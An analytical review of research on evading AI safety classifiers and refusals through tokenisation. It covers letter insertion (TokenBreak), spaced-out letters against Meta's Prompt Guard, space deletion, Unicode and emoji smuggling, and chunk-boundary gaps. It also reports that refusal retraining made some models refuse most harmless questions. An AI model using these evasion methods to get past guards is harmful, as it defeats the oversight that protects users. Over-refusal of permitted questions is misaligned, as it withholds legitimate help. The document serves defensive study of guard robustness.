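Deleting a space also gives the tokeniser more ways to split the text wrongly. If the tokeniser always cuts at the space, "now here" can be split in 2² × 2³ = 32 ways, because "now" has two gaps between letters and "here" has three. "Nowhere" has six gaps, so it can be split in 2⁶ = 64 ways. Each deleted space doubles the number of possible splits, though most of them need pieces that the vocabulary lacks. Text placed in front of a message can also change a cut where the two meet, because its last word runs straight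 into the message's first word.

Deleting spaces also helps, because it turns "l o t t e r y" back into "lottery", whereas a tokeniser that keeps the spaces may produce seven separate letters. A guard trained on text without spaces may handle many odd token boundaries too, because the surrounding words hint at the meaning. In "The bus is nowhere, so climb aboard", for example, "climb aboard" suggests that "nowhere" means "now here".

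### Token budgets

An inspection window holds a fixed number of tokens, but the number of characters that fit depends on the tokeniser. At an average of four characters per token, a text of 2,000 characters takes

2,000 ÷ 4 = 500 tokens,

which fits a 512-token window. At three characters per token the same text takes about 667 tokens and overflows the window by 155. The window holds 2,048 characters in the first case and 1,536 in the second. Markers at the start and end of the input use up a few places, and a guard such as Llama Guard 4 also needs room for its instructions and list of categories.

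An application can misjudge whether a text fits the guard's input limit if it counts tokens with the guarded model's tokeniser. It would count 500 tokens, treat the text as short enough, and send it to the guard in one piece. If the guard's tokeniser averages three characters per token and drops whatever doesn't fit, the guard doesn't process the last 464 characters.

Inserted characters can also push a text over the token limit. Adding one letter to each of 20 words in a 500-token text makes it only 20 characters longer, but if each of those words goes from one token to two, the text grows to 520 tokens and no longer fits.

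### Truncation, chunks and overlap

*Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways that guards handle texts longer than their token window. With truncation, the guard processes as many tokens as its window holds and drops the rest, usually the end of the text. With chunking, the application splits the text into segments and the guard scores each one separately. The whole text commonly receives the highest of these scores, so one flagged segment is enough to block it.

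Text added at the start moves the chunk boundaries through everything that follows. Suppose each word is one token and the window holds four. A notice about a lottery draw divides into

"the lottery draw starts" | "at noon in the" | "town hall".

With "dear members" in front, it divides into

"dear members the lottery" | "draw starts at noon" | "in the town hall".

The added words have split "lottery draw" across two windows and brought "in the town hall" back into one. The boundaries would fall in the same places as before only if the added text filled a whole number of windows.

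Overlapping windows protect short phrases from such splits. If each window repeats the last two words of the one before, the second window reads "the lottery draw starts" and contains the phrase whole. In general, with windows of W tokens and an overlap of o tokens, a new window starts every W − o tokens. Take any run of tokens and find the last window that starts at or before it. The run begins at most W − o − 1 tokens after the start of that window, because otherwise another window would already have started. This leaves at least

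W − (W − o − 1) = o + 1

places, so any run of up to o + 1 tokens lies whole in some window, provided the windows cover the text to its end.

More overlap means more work. A text of N tokens, if longer than one window, needs 1 + (N − W)/(W − o) windows, with the fraction rounded up. For 2,000 tokens and a window of 512 this gives:

| Overlap (tokens) | Longest run certain to lie whole in a window | Windows to scan |
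|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 128 | 129 | 5 |
| 256 | 257 | 7 |
| 384 | 385 | 13 |
| 511 | 512 | 1,489 |

Each extra window also adds a chance of a false positive. If a guard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless windows and these errors were independent, it would block 3.9% of harmless texts with four windows and 12.2% of those with thirteen. Overlapping windows share much of their text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, and the real increase would probably be smaller.

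The guarantee covers only unbroken runs of tokens. Zhou and colleagues found that guards can miss content spread over a long input, even with overlapping windows, while the guarded model processes the whole input and can still understand it. This mismatch comes from how much text each model processes at once, so it could occur even if both models split the text into identical tokens.

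## The case that the classifier's tokeniser is the weak point

Three researchers at HiddenLayer, a company that sells security products for AI systems, found that added letters never fooled a Unigram classifier. Alongside the TokenBreak study, they published a shorter account for people who run safety classifiers, *The TokenBreak Attack* (Evans, Schulz and Yeung, 2025), in which they call the tokeniser the root cause and advise readers to choose models that use Unigram.

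### From the tokeniser to the model family

The work started with a single detector of prompt injections. The team found that adding letters to the front of certain words made the detector pass a text it had previously flagged, although the language model behind it responded as before. They then automated the change and tried it on many classifiers from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, including some for spam and toxic language. It worked on many and failed on others. The team found that the resistant models shared the Unigram tokenisation algorithm.

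One explanation for why adding a letter to a word can get an attack past the classifier is that, under BPE and WordPiece, the letter breaks up a token that the classifier has learned to treat as a sign of an attack, while Unigram keeps the word whole. The guarded model can still work out the intended word.

Developers take a tokeniser together with the base model, so anyone who knows a classifier's model family also knows its tokenisation algorithm. BERT and DistilBERT use WordPiece, RoBERTa uses BPE, and DeBERTa-v2 and v3 use Unigram. The family is therefore enough to predict whether adding letters will fool the classifier. Evans and colleagues report that their predictions were right. They found that the change never fooled a DeBERTa-v2 or v3 model and always fooled DistilBERT models, but they don't say how many models they made predictions for.

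If the argument holds, a developer can fix the weakness by choosing a classifier from a Unigram family, without an extra filter or new training data. A single Unigram classifier that could be bypassed by adding letters would be enough to refute the rule. HiddenLayer has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells a tool that identifies a model's family.

### Nine classifiers and three tasks

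Schulz and colleagues tested the rule on nine classifiers, one for each algorithm on each of three tasks (detecting prompt injection, spam and toxic language). They ran 1,000 samples through each classifier. The table gives the conditional bypass rates, with the means added.

| Tokeniser | Prompt-injection detector | Spam and toxicity classifiers, lower rate first | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
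| BPE | 2.09% | 4.28%, 25.26% | 10.54% |
| WordPiece | 11.90% | 76.05%, 78.93% | 55.63% |
| Unigram | 0% | 0%, 0% | 0% |

Unigram has the lowest rate on all three tasks and WordPiece the highest. This is unlikely to be luck, because if the classifiers differed only by chance, Unigram would have the lowest rate on all three about once in 27 times (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3).

The rates also vary widely within each row. BPE's highest rate is twelve times its lowest, and one BPE classifier did worse than the WordPiece injection detector. So we can predict from the algorithm that a BPE or WordPiece classifier will sometimes fail, but we can't predict well how often.

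The highest rates, up to 79%, come from spam and toxicity. The text in these tasks is often read by a person, who can easily understand "slottery", and Evans and colleagues are particularly concerned about spam that a mail filter has wrongly passed. For prompt injection, where the classifier protects a language model, the rates are much lower, at 2% and 12%, though these are still real weaknesses in a security product.

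### A Unigram tokeniser in front of other classifiers

Schulz and colleagues also tested a defence for developers who can't replace their classifier. A Unigram tokeniser first cuts the text, and a program then translates the pieces into tokens from the classifier's own vocabulary. The classifier needs no retraining. For "slottery", a WordPiece classifier would receive its own tokens for "s" and "lottery" instead of "slot" and "##tery".

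Averaged over the six BPE and WordPiece classifiers, the conditional bypass rate fell from 33.09% to 12.63%, a reduction of

(33.09 − 12.63) ÷ 33.09 = 62%.

This is better evidence for HiddenLayer's argument than the comparison between classifiers, because each classifier's architecture and training stay the same and only how the text is split into tokens changes. A fall that large would be hard to explain if the splits had little to do with the misses.

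The average doesn't show what caused the other 38%. If the cuts had caused every miss and the translation worked perfectly, the rate should have dropped close to zero, as it did for the Unigram classifiers. The Unigram tokeniser may have broken some of the altered words itself, as it would break "slottery" if "s" had a low enough score. Some of its pieces may also have been missing from the classifier's vocabulary, so that the translation had to split them again. Either fault would still lie in the tokenisation. But the stray "s" also stays in the input as its own token, and if that alone was enough to change a verdict, the classifier had learned to rely on tidy text.

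The 62% is also an inexact measure of the tokeniser's share. Translation splits ordinary text, too, into tokens in ways the classifier isn't used to, which could make it flag more messages of every kind, including harmless ones. Part of the fall would then have nothing to do with repaired words. A developer who adopted the defence would also need to test it against texts altered to exploit the extra tokeniser.

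### One classifier in each cell

Each of the nine figures in the table describes a single classifier. Among the families that Evans and colleagues list, only DeBERTa uses Unigram, and it also differs from BERT in its attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another. The classifiers' training data may differ as well. If DeBERTa classifiers resisted added letters because of their architecture or training, the table would look the same. The calculation showing that luck was an unlikely explanation doesn't rule out these other causes, because the architecture changes together with the tokeniser on every task.

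The two injection detectors at the extremes differ in more than their tokenisers. The Unigram detector flagged only 35.6% of the unaltered samples, while the WordPiece detector flagged far more. The other figures in the WordPiece detector's column follow from its bypass rate.

| Out of 1,000 samples | Unigram detector | WordPiece detector |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged unaltered | 356 | about 588 |
| Missed once altered | 0 | about 70 |
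| Still flagged | 356 | about 518 |

An attacker who altered a text only where necessary would have got 644 of the 1,000 texts past the Unigram detector and about 482 past the WordPiece one. A developer who followed the advice and switched from WordPiece to Unigram would have ended up with a weaker filter, even against attackers who knew the trick. This comparison leaves out false positives, and the WordPiece detector may have flagged more harmless text. But it does show that a detector can have a conditional bypass rate of 0% and still miss most attacks.

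The Unigram detector's low starting point may also have made its conditional rate look better. A detector that flags about a third of the attacks probably flags the plainest ones, which contain several telltale words. As with the mail filter, a verdict based on several words can stay the same when one is lost. The 588 texts that the WordPiece detector flagged may include many whose verdict depended on a single word. A fairer test would set both detectors to flag the same share of harmless text and then alter only the attacks that both caught.

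The sample is large enough. If a detector misses none of 356 independent texts, we can be 95% confident that its true miss rate r on such texts is below about 0.84%, the value at which (1 − r)³⁵⁶ = 0.05. More samples would narrow that range but would not show whether the tokeniser was responsible.

### Models that differ only in their tokeniser

To isolate the tokeniser, researchers need models that are alike in every other respect. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, built such a set for language models. They trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture, starting values and mix of training data, and gave each a different existing tokeniser. They then tested the models on easy multiple-choice questions and on versions that native speakers had altered to imitate real errors, such as typing mistakes, missing spaces and faulty scans. Their measure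 is the relative drop in accuracy,

(accuracy on plain questions − accuracy on altered questions) ÷ accuracy on plain questions.

A model that answers 80% of the plain questions correctly and 68% of the altered ones has a drop of 0.15. The table shows seven of the 14 models, ordered by their drop on English text with errors. The last column covers text in decorative Unicode characters, such as circled letters.

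| Tokeniser | Algorithm | Drop with English errors | Drop with decorative characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | its own | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Comma | BPE | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| XGLM | Unigram | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 | BPE | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| ByT5 | none, reads bytes | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| mBERT | WordPiece | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Aya | BPE | 0.19 | 0.58 |

The Unigram model did well with English errors, but one BPE model was slightly better. The BPE models ranged from 0.11 to 0.19, and the Unigram and WordPiece results both fell within that range. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little on a set built from 40 questions. The algorithm alone evidently doesn't determine how well a model handles these errors.

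The Unigram model has a large advantage only in the last column, and Altıntaş and colleagues attribute it to the NFKC normalisation in XGLM's tokeniser. A BPE tokeniser with the same normalisation should get much of the same benefit.

These results support HiddenLayer's broader point that tokenisers matter. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokeniser design is the dominant factor in how well the models cope with altered text, since the average drop changed little between models of 300 million and 7 billion parameters. They tentatively explain TokenMonster's result by noting that its developer limited how many ways the same word can be tokenised, which gives the model more consistent input. This fits the idea that broken words cause the drop. However, existing tokenisers differ in vocabulary, clean-up, training text and algorithm, and even this experiment can't show which of these causes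 the effect. It also tested language models on natural mistakes, whereas an attacker picks the change that hurts a guard most.

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) found that random character edits changed slightly more tokens with a Unigram tokeniser than with WordPiece or BPE tokenisers. It counted the token insertions, deletions and substitutions separating the clean text from the edited text, then divided by the number of tokens in the clean text. At a noise level of 0.1, the result was 0.86 for T5's SentencePiece tokeniser, which uses Unigram, 0.72 for WordPiece, and between 0.66 and 0.71 for three BPE tokenisers.

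These numbers are consistent with the zeros in the TokenBreak study. Random edits also replace or remove letters inside words, and once "lottery" has lost a letter, no algorithm can find "lottery" in it. Adding a letter in front leaves the word's own letters side by side, so Unigram can keep them together. Its advantage is probably limited to alterations of that kind, and a developer can't count on attackers to use only those.

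### What the guarded model did with the altered texts

For prompt injection, the evidence that a guarded model complies with altered texts consists of three examples with a model of 0.6 billion parameters. In each, a BPE detector flagged the original and passed the altered version, while the language model handled both in the same way. Evans and colleagues, who describe the examples, add that nothing undesirable resulted. The examples therefore show that the model understood the altered texts, but they don't measure end-to-end success.

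The guarded model's small size partly supports HiddenLayer's case. If a model with 0.6 billion parameters can understand a message despite an added letter, most larger models presumably can too, so the alteration will seldom garble the message. This does not show whether a larger model would then comply.

### Prompt Guard, a Unigram guard with two weaknesses

Meta's Prompt Guard is the main counterexample to the advice to choose Unigram. Both versions are DeBERTa models with Unigram tokenisers, and researchers have misled both.

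Meta fine-tuned the first version from mDeBERTa-v3, a multilingual DeBERTa model, and released it with Llama 3.1 in 2024. In late July, Robust Intelligence (2024), a security company that is now part of Cisco, reported that putting spaces between the letters of a text and removing the punctuation made the guard fail. Cisco's *Bypassing Meta's Llama Classifier*, which carries the same findings, reports a test on 450 harmful prompts. The guard flagged all 450 in their original form and only one after the change, a conditional bypass rate of 99.8%, which is higher than any in the TokenBreak study.

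Putting spaces between the letters of a text is a different change from adding a letter, so this case doesn't contradict HiddenLayer's prediction about added letters. It does weaken the general advice, because comparing whole splits only helps when one of the possible splits contains the word, and none does if the tokeniser keeps the spaces between the letters.

Robust Intelligence concluded that the guard failed because Meta's training had taught it little about single letters. The company compared each token's row in the guard's table with the same row in the base model, and found that the rows for single letters had hardly changed, while those for words such as "poem" and "passage" had changed more. The comparison is suggestive, but all the changes were tiny, averaging less than 0.0003. Further training also alters the layers that combine tokens, so a guard could learn to handle spaced-out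 words while the rows for single letters stay almost the same. The failure required both a tokeniser that produced single letters and a guard that couldn't interpret them, so removing either might have prevented it.

Meta changed both the tokenisation and the training data in Prompt Guard 2, released in April 2025. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a "tokenization fix" against inserted spaces and fragmented words, and a larger training set that included attacks from tests of earlier versions. Meta also narrowed the guard's task to detecting explicit attempts to override instructions, and changed the loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training. The larger version is still based on mDeBERTa, so the model family and the tokenisation algorithm stayed the same.

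The new version raised detection on Meta's private English test from 21.2% to 97.5%, with the threshold set so that the guard flagged 1% of harmless texts. Meta and Chennabasappa et al. both credit the loss function for the improvement, and neither reports a test of the new tokeniser with everything else held constant. The rise therefore isn't evidence that the tokeniser was the main problem, or that the fix worked. In its documentation, *Prompt Guard*, Meta tells developers to move to the second version. The first was still available in November 2025 or later, and its public record, Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, lists about 4.5 million downloads, though that doesn't measure how many systems run it.

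Prompt Guard 2's fix relies on deleting spaces. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), a paper on hate speech detection, had already proposed removing spaces from both the training text and the text being tested. It describes this as possible only for classifiers that read single characters, because classifiers that read words need the spaces to find them. Prompt Guard 2 falls between the two types, since it deletes the spaces and then has to infer where the words were.

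Chester showed in June 2025, nine days before HiddenLayer's post, that an attacker can exploit the guessing by choosing neighbouring words that cause wrong cuts, like the accidental one in "in any". The words the guard relies on then become parts of unrelated tokens. A chat model that keeps the spaces doesn't merge the words in this way.

Chester also used a tool that estimates how much each token contributes to a verdict. It showed that the guard's verdict on his test sentence depended largely on a couple of tokens, and when the altered wording removed them, the verdict changed to harmless. In at least one case, Qwen 2.5 began to follow the altered text. Chester worked with single examples, so his finding shows that the weakness exists but not how often it occurs.

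Chester found a weakness in Prompt Guard 2, which should have been a safe choice by HiddenLayer's rule. The weakness comes from combining Unigram with a clean-up step that deletes spaces. A classifier's model family doesn't reveal this step, because Meta modified the clean-up for this one guard. Chester's first attempts, which made small spelling changes inside words, also got past the guard.

### HiddenLayer's reply and its later advice

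In the TokenBreak study, Schulz and colleagues respond to Chester's finding. They say his method applies specifically to Prompt Guard 2 and other Unigram models, and often produces texts that the guarded model can't fully understand. They argue that adding letters leaves a text clear enough for the guarded model to act on.

Chester largely concedes the point about understanding. He notes that some wordings that confuse the guard make little sense to the model behind it, and he offers no formula for texts that a guarded model will always accept and comprehend. An extra letter also plausibly does less harm to a sentence than an extra word that doesn't belong. But neither side measured how often the guarded model understood the text. HiddenLayer again relies on the handful of examples with the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and Chester relies on his case with Qwen 2.5.

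The reply does little to defend the advice to choose Unigram. Even if many of Chester's texts fail on the guarded model, an attacker can keep trying until one works, and the reply accepts that a method exists for misleading Unigram guards. A narrower part of HiddenLayer's argument still holds and is useful. When letters appear in front of words, Unigram keeps more words intact, and restoring the words removes a good part of the misses.

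HiddenLayer's position has since shifted. Yeung (2026), in *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs*, still describes added letters as an attack on BPE and WordPiece classifiers, but no longer recommends choosing Unigram. He now adds that classifiers often haven't been trained on such alterations, which makes the altered text almost impossible for them to flag. He recommends inspecting both the raw text and the tokens, normalising Unicode and continuing to test models against new techniques.

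## The case that the classifier's training and size are the weak point

A rival view starts from Yeung's later explanation that classifiers often have no training on altered text. Suppose a guard splits "slottery" into "slot" + "tery" and misses a message about the lottery. The chat model behind it may split the word in the same place, since most open chat models use BPE, and still give a sensible answer about the lottery. If so, the fragments carry enough information to recover the word, and the guard fails because it can't use that information. The chat model has billions of parameters and was trained on an enormous amount of misspelt text. A guard such as the larger Llama Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters, and its developers may have trained it mostly on tidy examples of attacks. On this view, the moved token boundary only exposes the guard's weaker comprehension.

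The argument shows that a broken word isn't enough to cause a miss. The tokeniser still matters, because a guard with poor comprehension may do well if its tokeniser keeps the word whole, as the Unigram classifiers in the TokenBreak study did. The two views differ over whether a different tokeniser or better comprehension would prevent more misses. If comprehension is the main problem, a larger or better-trained guard should catch altered text with its old tokeniser, and weak guards should also fail on changes that leave every word intact. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) examines such failures, in which a guard's verdict depends on how a response is phrased. It argues that a guard has to cope with ordinary rewording before it can withstand deliberate attacks.

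### Earlier work on character noise

Researchers noticed the problem before language models had guards. Belinkov and Bisk reported in 2018 that natural and artificial noise both break neural machine translation systems. DeepWordBug (2018), an attack on text classifiers, changed characters in the words that mattered most to the classifier. In 2019, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton studied deliberate misspellings and proposed countering them with better word recognition, treating the fault as a failure to recognise words. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) extend this explanation to guards in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, attributing earlier evasions to classifiers that relied too heavily on learned features and had too little variety in their training.

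### Refusals that weaken inside one model

Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, studied broken words without any guard. The three work at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, and they looked at chat models' own refusals. A chat model learns to refuse harmful requests through alignment, a stage of training that follows its general training on text. At the first token of a reply, the model gives every possible token a score. Li and colleagues compared the scores of words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", with those of words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure":

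gap = highest refusal score − highest compliance score.

A positive gap means the model is about to refuse. The attack inserted spaces inside words, keeping every letter, at positions chosen to lower the gap. Five models each received 50 harmful prompts. For four of them, another language model judged the replies to prompts whose gap had turned negative. The table gives the results.

| Model | Refused unaltered | Gap turned negative | Replies judged fully harmful | Replies judged partly harmful |
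|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 46 | 12 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 39 | 10 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41 | 41 | 5 | 11 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 49 | 42 | 3 (of 41 judged) | 9 (of 41 judged) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 49 | 41 | not judged | not judged |

The spaces turned the gap negative for 80% to 100% of the refused prompts. Li and colleagues report that 48% of the 167 judged replies were harmful. Of these 80 harmful replies, 30 (18% of all judged replies) fulfilled the request completely, and 50 did so in part, with significant caveats. In the remaining 87 replies, the model began as if to comply but gave nothing harmful. The gap therefore measures how a reply starts and is only a rough guide to whether the full reply is harmful.

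The high rates also depend on choosing where to put the spaces. With spaces in random places, Qwen-3-4B's gap turned negative for 29% of prompts instead of 86%.

Each of these tests involves one model and one tokeniser, so there is no mismatch. The model interprets the request and either answers or refuses it using the same tokens. A safety mechanism can therefore fail on broken words without a mismatch.

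The finding also makes it harder to estimate how often an attack will succeed end to end. An alteration that weakens the guarded model's refusals but leaves the request legible can get more texts past the guard and also make the model more likely to comply, so a developer can't assume that the two layers will fail independently.

### Separating broken words from other changes

Inserting any character alters the input, so Li and colleagues checked whether splitting words was responsible for the effect. On Qwen-3-4B, they tried eight kinds of Unicode change that add tokens next to the important words without splitting them. These changes moved the gap by 0.48 on average, compared with 1.07 for ordinary spaces. Splitting evidently matters, though the added tokens also had some effect.

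A much larger test replaced single characters one at a time, about 520,000 times across four models. Every replacement changed the tokens, but only 13% to 25% moved the gap by more than 1. The sensitive positions were mostly in words that made the request recognisable as harmful. In the mail filter example, damaging "lottery" in "lottery ticket for my uncle" would matter much more than damaging "uncle".

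They then altered one word per attempt, either a safety-related word or a neutral one, in 200 prompts, with up to 200 attempts on each. In all six models tested, altering safety-related words produced replies without the usual refusal phrases for 16 to 28 percentage points more of the prompts than altering neutral words did. The sixth model was a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. When a language model judged the replies for actual harm, the difference held in only four of the six.

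These controls support the tokeniser explanation, because they tie the failure to particular broken words. Another comparison points to training. In three models, the average gap on unaltered prompts was between 1.6 and 2.6 before alignment and between 9.0 and 15.7 after it, so most of the refusal signal that the spaces disrupt comes from alignment. Li and colleagues infer that the models learned to understand fragments from general training on messy text, but learned during alignment to refuse only tidy requests.

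Their direct evidence of understanding is modest. They gave the models 20 broken words one at a time and asked what each referred to. Gemma recovered 30% of them, Qwen-2.5-7B recovered 60%, and the other models fell in between. The models may do better with a whole request, since a sentence gives more context than an isolated word. But a model that fails to recognise half the words clearly has some trouble reading them.

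Step-by-step reasoning provides a better test because it doesn't change the tokeniser or the model's parameters. With reasoning mode on, Qwen-3-4B often wrote out the intended word before refusing, and attacks succeeded on 3 of 200 prompts, down from 11. The tokens had contained enough information, but the model needed extra steps to use it. The effect varied by model. On 50 altered prompts, an instruction to analyse the request before answering raised Mistral's refusals from 36% to 62% but lowered Llama's from 70% to 64%.

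### What the refusal training left out

Li and colleagues searched 30,000 examples from three public alignment datasets for deliberately broken words and found none. When they tested their search program on artificial examples, it found all the texts with digits in place of letters and 99% of those with odd capitals, but only 30% of those with three inserted spaces and 53% of those with six.

Those misses matter less than they seem to. If the datasets had contained just nine prompts with three inserted spaces each, the program would have missed all nine with a probability of

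0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04.

If real prompts of this kind resemble the artificial ones, they must be extremely rare in these datasets. The larger uncertainty is whether the public datasets represent what the five models learned from, because developers keep their alignment data private.

If missing examples are the cause, supplying them should help. Li and colleagues altered half of the harmful prompts in a training set and retrained the models in two ways. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce a given reply, here a refusal. In preference training, it learns to favour one of two replies to the same prompt. They then attacked the models with up to 200 altered versions of each of 200 new harmful prompts, and also asked them 250 harmless questions of a kind that models tend to refuse wrongly. The table shows the results for their largest standard training size.

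| Model | Attack success: before / supervised / preference | Harmless questions refused: before / supervised / preference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% / 6.0% / 35.5% | 7.2% / 66.8% / 7.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% / 30.5% / 28.0% | 11.2% / 30.4% / 10.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0% / 1.5% / 18.0% | 6.0% / 66.8% / 5.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8.5% / 7.5% / 11.0% | 8.0% / 13.6% / 8.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0% / 8.5% / 11.0% | 4.4% / 32.4% / 3.6% |

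Li and colleagues say that supervised training fixed the weakness in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but it also made Llama and Gemma refuse two thirds of the harmless questions. The claim is doubtful for Mistral, because attack success fell by only 4.5 points. Li and colleagues also warn against relying on differences of less than 10 points, because three automated judges gave quite different absolute rates for the same replies. Mistral's result on the space test did change, with the gap turning negative for 22% of refused prompts instead of 94%.

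The altered examples may have contributed little even where attack success fell. In Llama, the share of gaps turned negative fell by 55 points after supervised training that included them, and by 49 points after the same training with unaltered prompts. After the training with unaltered prompts, the model refused 67.6% of harmless questions. Most of the change seems to have come from training the model to refuse more, whatever the spelling. Li and colleagues conclude that examples of broken text are necessary for a repair but not sufficient. Their results support the claim that the examples are not sufficient, but don't show that they are necessary, since training without them had nearly the same effect.

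Preference training avoided the extra refusals but gave no stable improvement. Its best result was the 7-point fall in attack success for Mistral. When Li and colleagues repeated that training with fewer examples and four different random starts, attack success was 20%, 22%, 25% and 37%, and the last figure is higher than before training. Llama showed no clear improvement even with more examples, nor did Qwen-2.5. Li and colleagues had too few examples to draw a conclusion about the other two models.

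This result weakens the case that the training data is to blame and that more data would solve the problem, but the test was narrow. Li and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added parameters in each model, and they describe altering the harmful prompts but not the harmless ones. A guard's developer can train the whole classifier and include many misspelt but harmless messages, so that it learns to tell a misspelt lottery advert from a misspelt shopping list.

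### Six guards and twelve character changes

Hackett and colleagues applied twelve kinds of character change to 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks, then ran the altered texts through five open guards and a commercial one, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield. Their evasion rate is the share of altered texts that a guard lets through, which includes texts it would have missed anyway. The last column below corrects for this by showing the net percentage drop in each guard's catches. For example, a guard that catches 80% of the unaltered texts and 60% of the altered ones has lost a quarter of its catches.

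| Guard | Caught unaltered: injections / jailbreaks | Average evasion: injections / jailbreaks | Catches lost on balance: injections / jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 99.1% / 100% | 88.0% / 91.7% | 88% / 92% |
| Meta Prompt Guard (first version) | 99.9% / 100% | 70.4% / 73.1% | 70% / 73% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 58.9% / 89.7% | 72.0% / 60.2% | 52% / 56% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 38.3% / 98.7% | 77.3% / 51.4% | 41% / 51% |
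| Nvidia NeMo Guard | not tested / 87.2% | not tested / 72.5% | not tested / 68% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 84.2% / not tested | 20.3% / not tested | 5% / not tested |

The correction is approximate for injections because the percentages of unaltered texts caught correspond to whole numbers of texts only in the original set of 650, before Hackett and colleagues removed the jailbreaks.

Comparing the two Protect AI guards comes close to testing the effect of training alone. The company built both on the same DeBERTa model with 184 million parameters, so they are the same size and, unless it changed the tokeniser in between, split text the same way. Version 1's detections of injections fell by 41% and version 2's by 5%. Neither the tokeniser's algorithm nor the guard's size can explain most of that difference, and training is the most likely explanation. But version 2 may flag more text of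 every kind, which a test on harmless messages would reveal. The three DeBERTa guards in this table all come from a Unigram family, yet their losses ranged from 5% to 73%, so knowing a guard's family would have told a developer very little about its resistance to these changes.

Only some of the twelve changes concern tokenisation in the narrow sense of where words break. The next table groups eleven of them by their effect on the guard's input. The twelfth put spaces between letters, as did the test that defeated Meta's first Prompt Guard.

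| Change | What reaches the guard's vocabulary | Average evasion: injections / jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Some letters deleted | Broken words made of familiar characters | 26.8% / 8.0% |
| Letters replaced by digits | Broken words made of familiar characters | 81.2% / 94.6% |
| Text turned upside down | Reordered text, partly in unusual characters | 63.5% / 100% |
| Text running right to left | Familiar characters in reverse order | 78.7% / 99.2% |
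| Look-alikes, accents, underlines, full-width letters, invisible characters between letters | Depends on the clean-up: restored words, broken words or unknown characters | Mostly 44% to 76% |
| Text hidden in invisible Unicode tags | Possibly nothing, or unknown characters | 90.2% / 81.8% |
| Text hidden in an emoji | Possibly little more than the emoji | 100% / 100% |

Text hidden in an emoji had the highest evasion rate, but it is poor evidence for either view. If a guard's normalisation step deletes the hidden characters, the fault lies in that step, and neither a better vocabulary nor a larger model would help because the guard never receives the text. If the tokeniser keeps the characters but has no entries for them, the guard receives unknown tokens, which is a gap in its vocabulary rather than a misplaced token boundary.

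Deleting letters and substituting digits are the clearest examples of changes that move token boundaries, and their results differ widely. Averaged over the guards in each test, 24% of unaltered injections and 5% of unaltered jailbreaks got through. Deleting letters raised these rates by only about three percentage points. A missing letter can break up a word as thoroughly as an added one, so the guards must have handled most of the breaks, perhaps because enough words were left intact. Substituting digits can damage nearly every word in a text, which leaves a guard little context to interpret it.

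Hackett and colleagues also tried eight methods that alter selected words, some by replacing them with words of similar meaning. One of these, TextFooler, got an average of 46% of injections and 48% of jailbreaks past the guards. Synonyms are real words with ordinary spelling, and the tokeniser has no particular trouble with them, so these failures are what the comprehension view predicts.

Results for individual guards fit that view less well. Meta's first Prompt Guard let through 2.8% of injections across the eight word-level methods, but 70.4% under the character changes. Protect AI's version 2 had the opposite pattern, letting through 67.9% of injections with altered words and 20.3% with altered characters. The comparison isn't quite even, because the word-level methods adapted each text to the guard's responses and the character changes didn't. Still, resistance to character changes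 appears to be separate from resistance to word changes, so training a guard for one may not provide the other.

Hackett and colleagues attribute the misses to differences between guards and language models in training data and in design, such as input size and the characters a guard supports. They ran the guards in front of GPT-4o-mini and did some checks on whether altered prompts still worked, but they say a more rigorous measurement is needed. Their rates therefore measure how often prompts got past a guard, not how often the language model then complied.

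### Training and size pull apart

People who hold the comprehension view often cite a guard's training and its small size together, though the evidence is stronger for one than for the other. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that at a typo rate of 10%, the smallest Gemma models lost 9.9% of their performance and the largest lost 3.7%. Larger models did better in other families too, but typos still lowered their performance.

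Altıntaş and colleagues found that size made little difference, which counts against the comprehension view. Among models with the same tokeniser and training, the average drop on altered questions was 0.26 with 300 million parameters, 0.26 with a billion and 0.22 with 7 billion. The one exception they note is that size did make a difference for the group of changes that includes typing errors and missing spaces, which is the group closest to an added letter.

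Models of equal size can differ far more than that. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well models identify what a user wants from a short request. Typing errors lowered accuracy by 11.7 points for Qwen2-7B and by 1.3 points for its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. If both models tokenise ordinary text the same way, as is likely, only training can explain the gap. The comparison used one random set of errors in 500 requests, so the exact figures could shift.

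*PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of how a safety classifier's size affects its performance. It trained three classifiers on the same Polish examples and tested them on 900 texts, then on the same texts with between one and 20 random errors in each. The scores are F1 for telling safe text from unsafe, from 0 to 1.

| Classifier | Clean text | Text with errors |
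|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, a small Polish relative of BERT | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.889 | 0.782 |
| Llama-PLLuM, 8 billion parameters, adapted to Polish | 0.815 | 0.721 |

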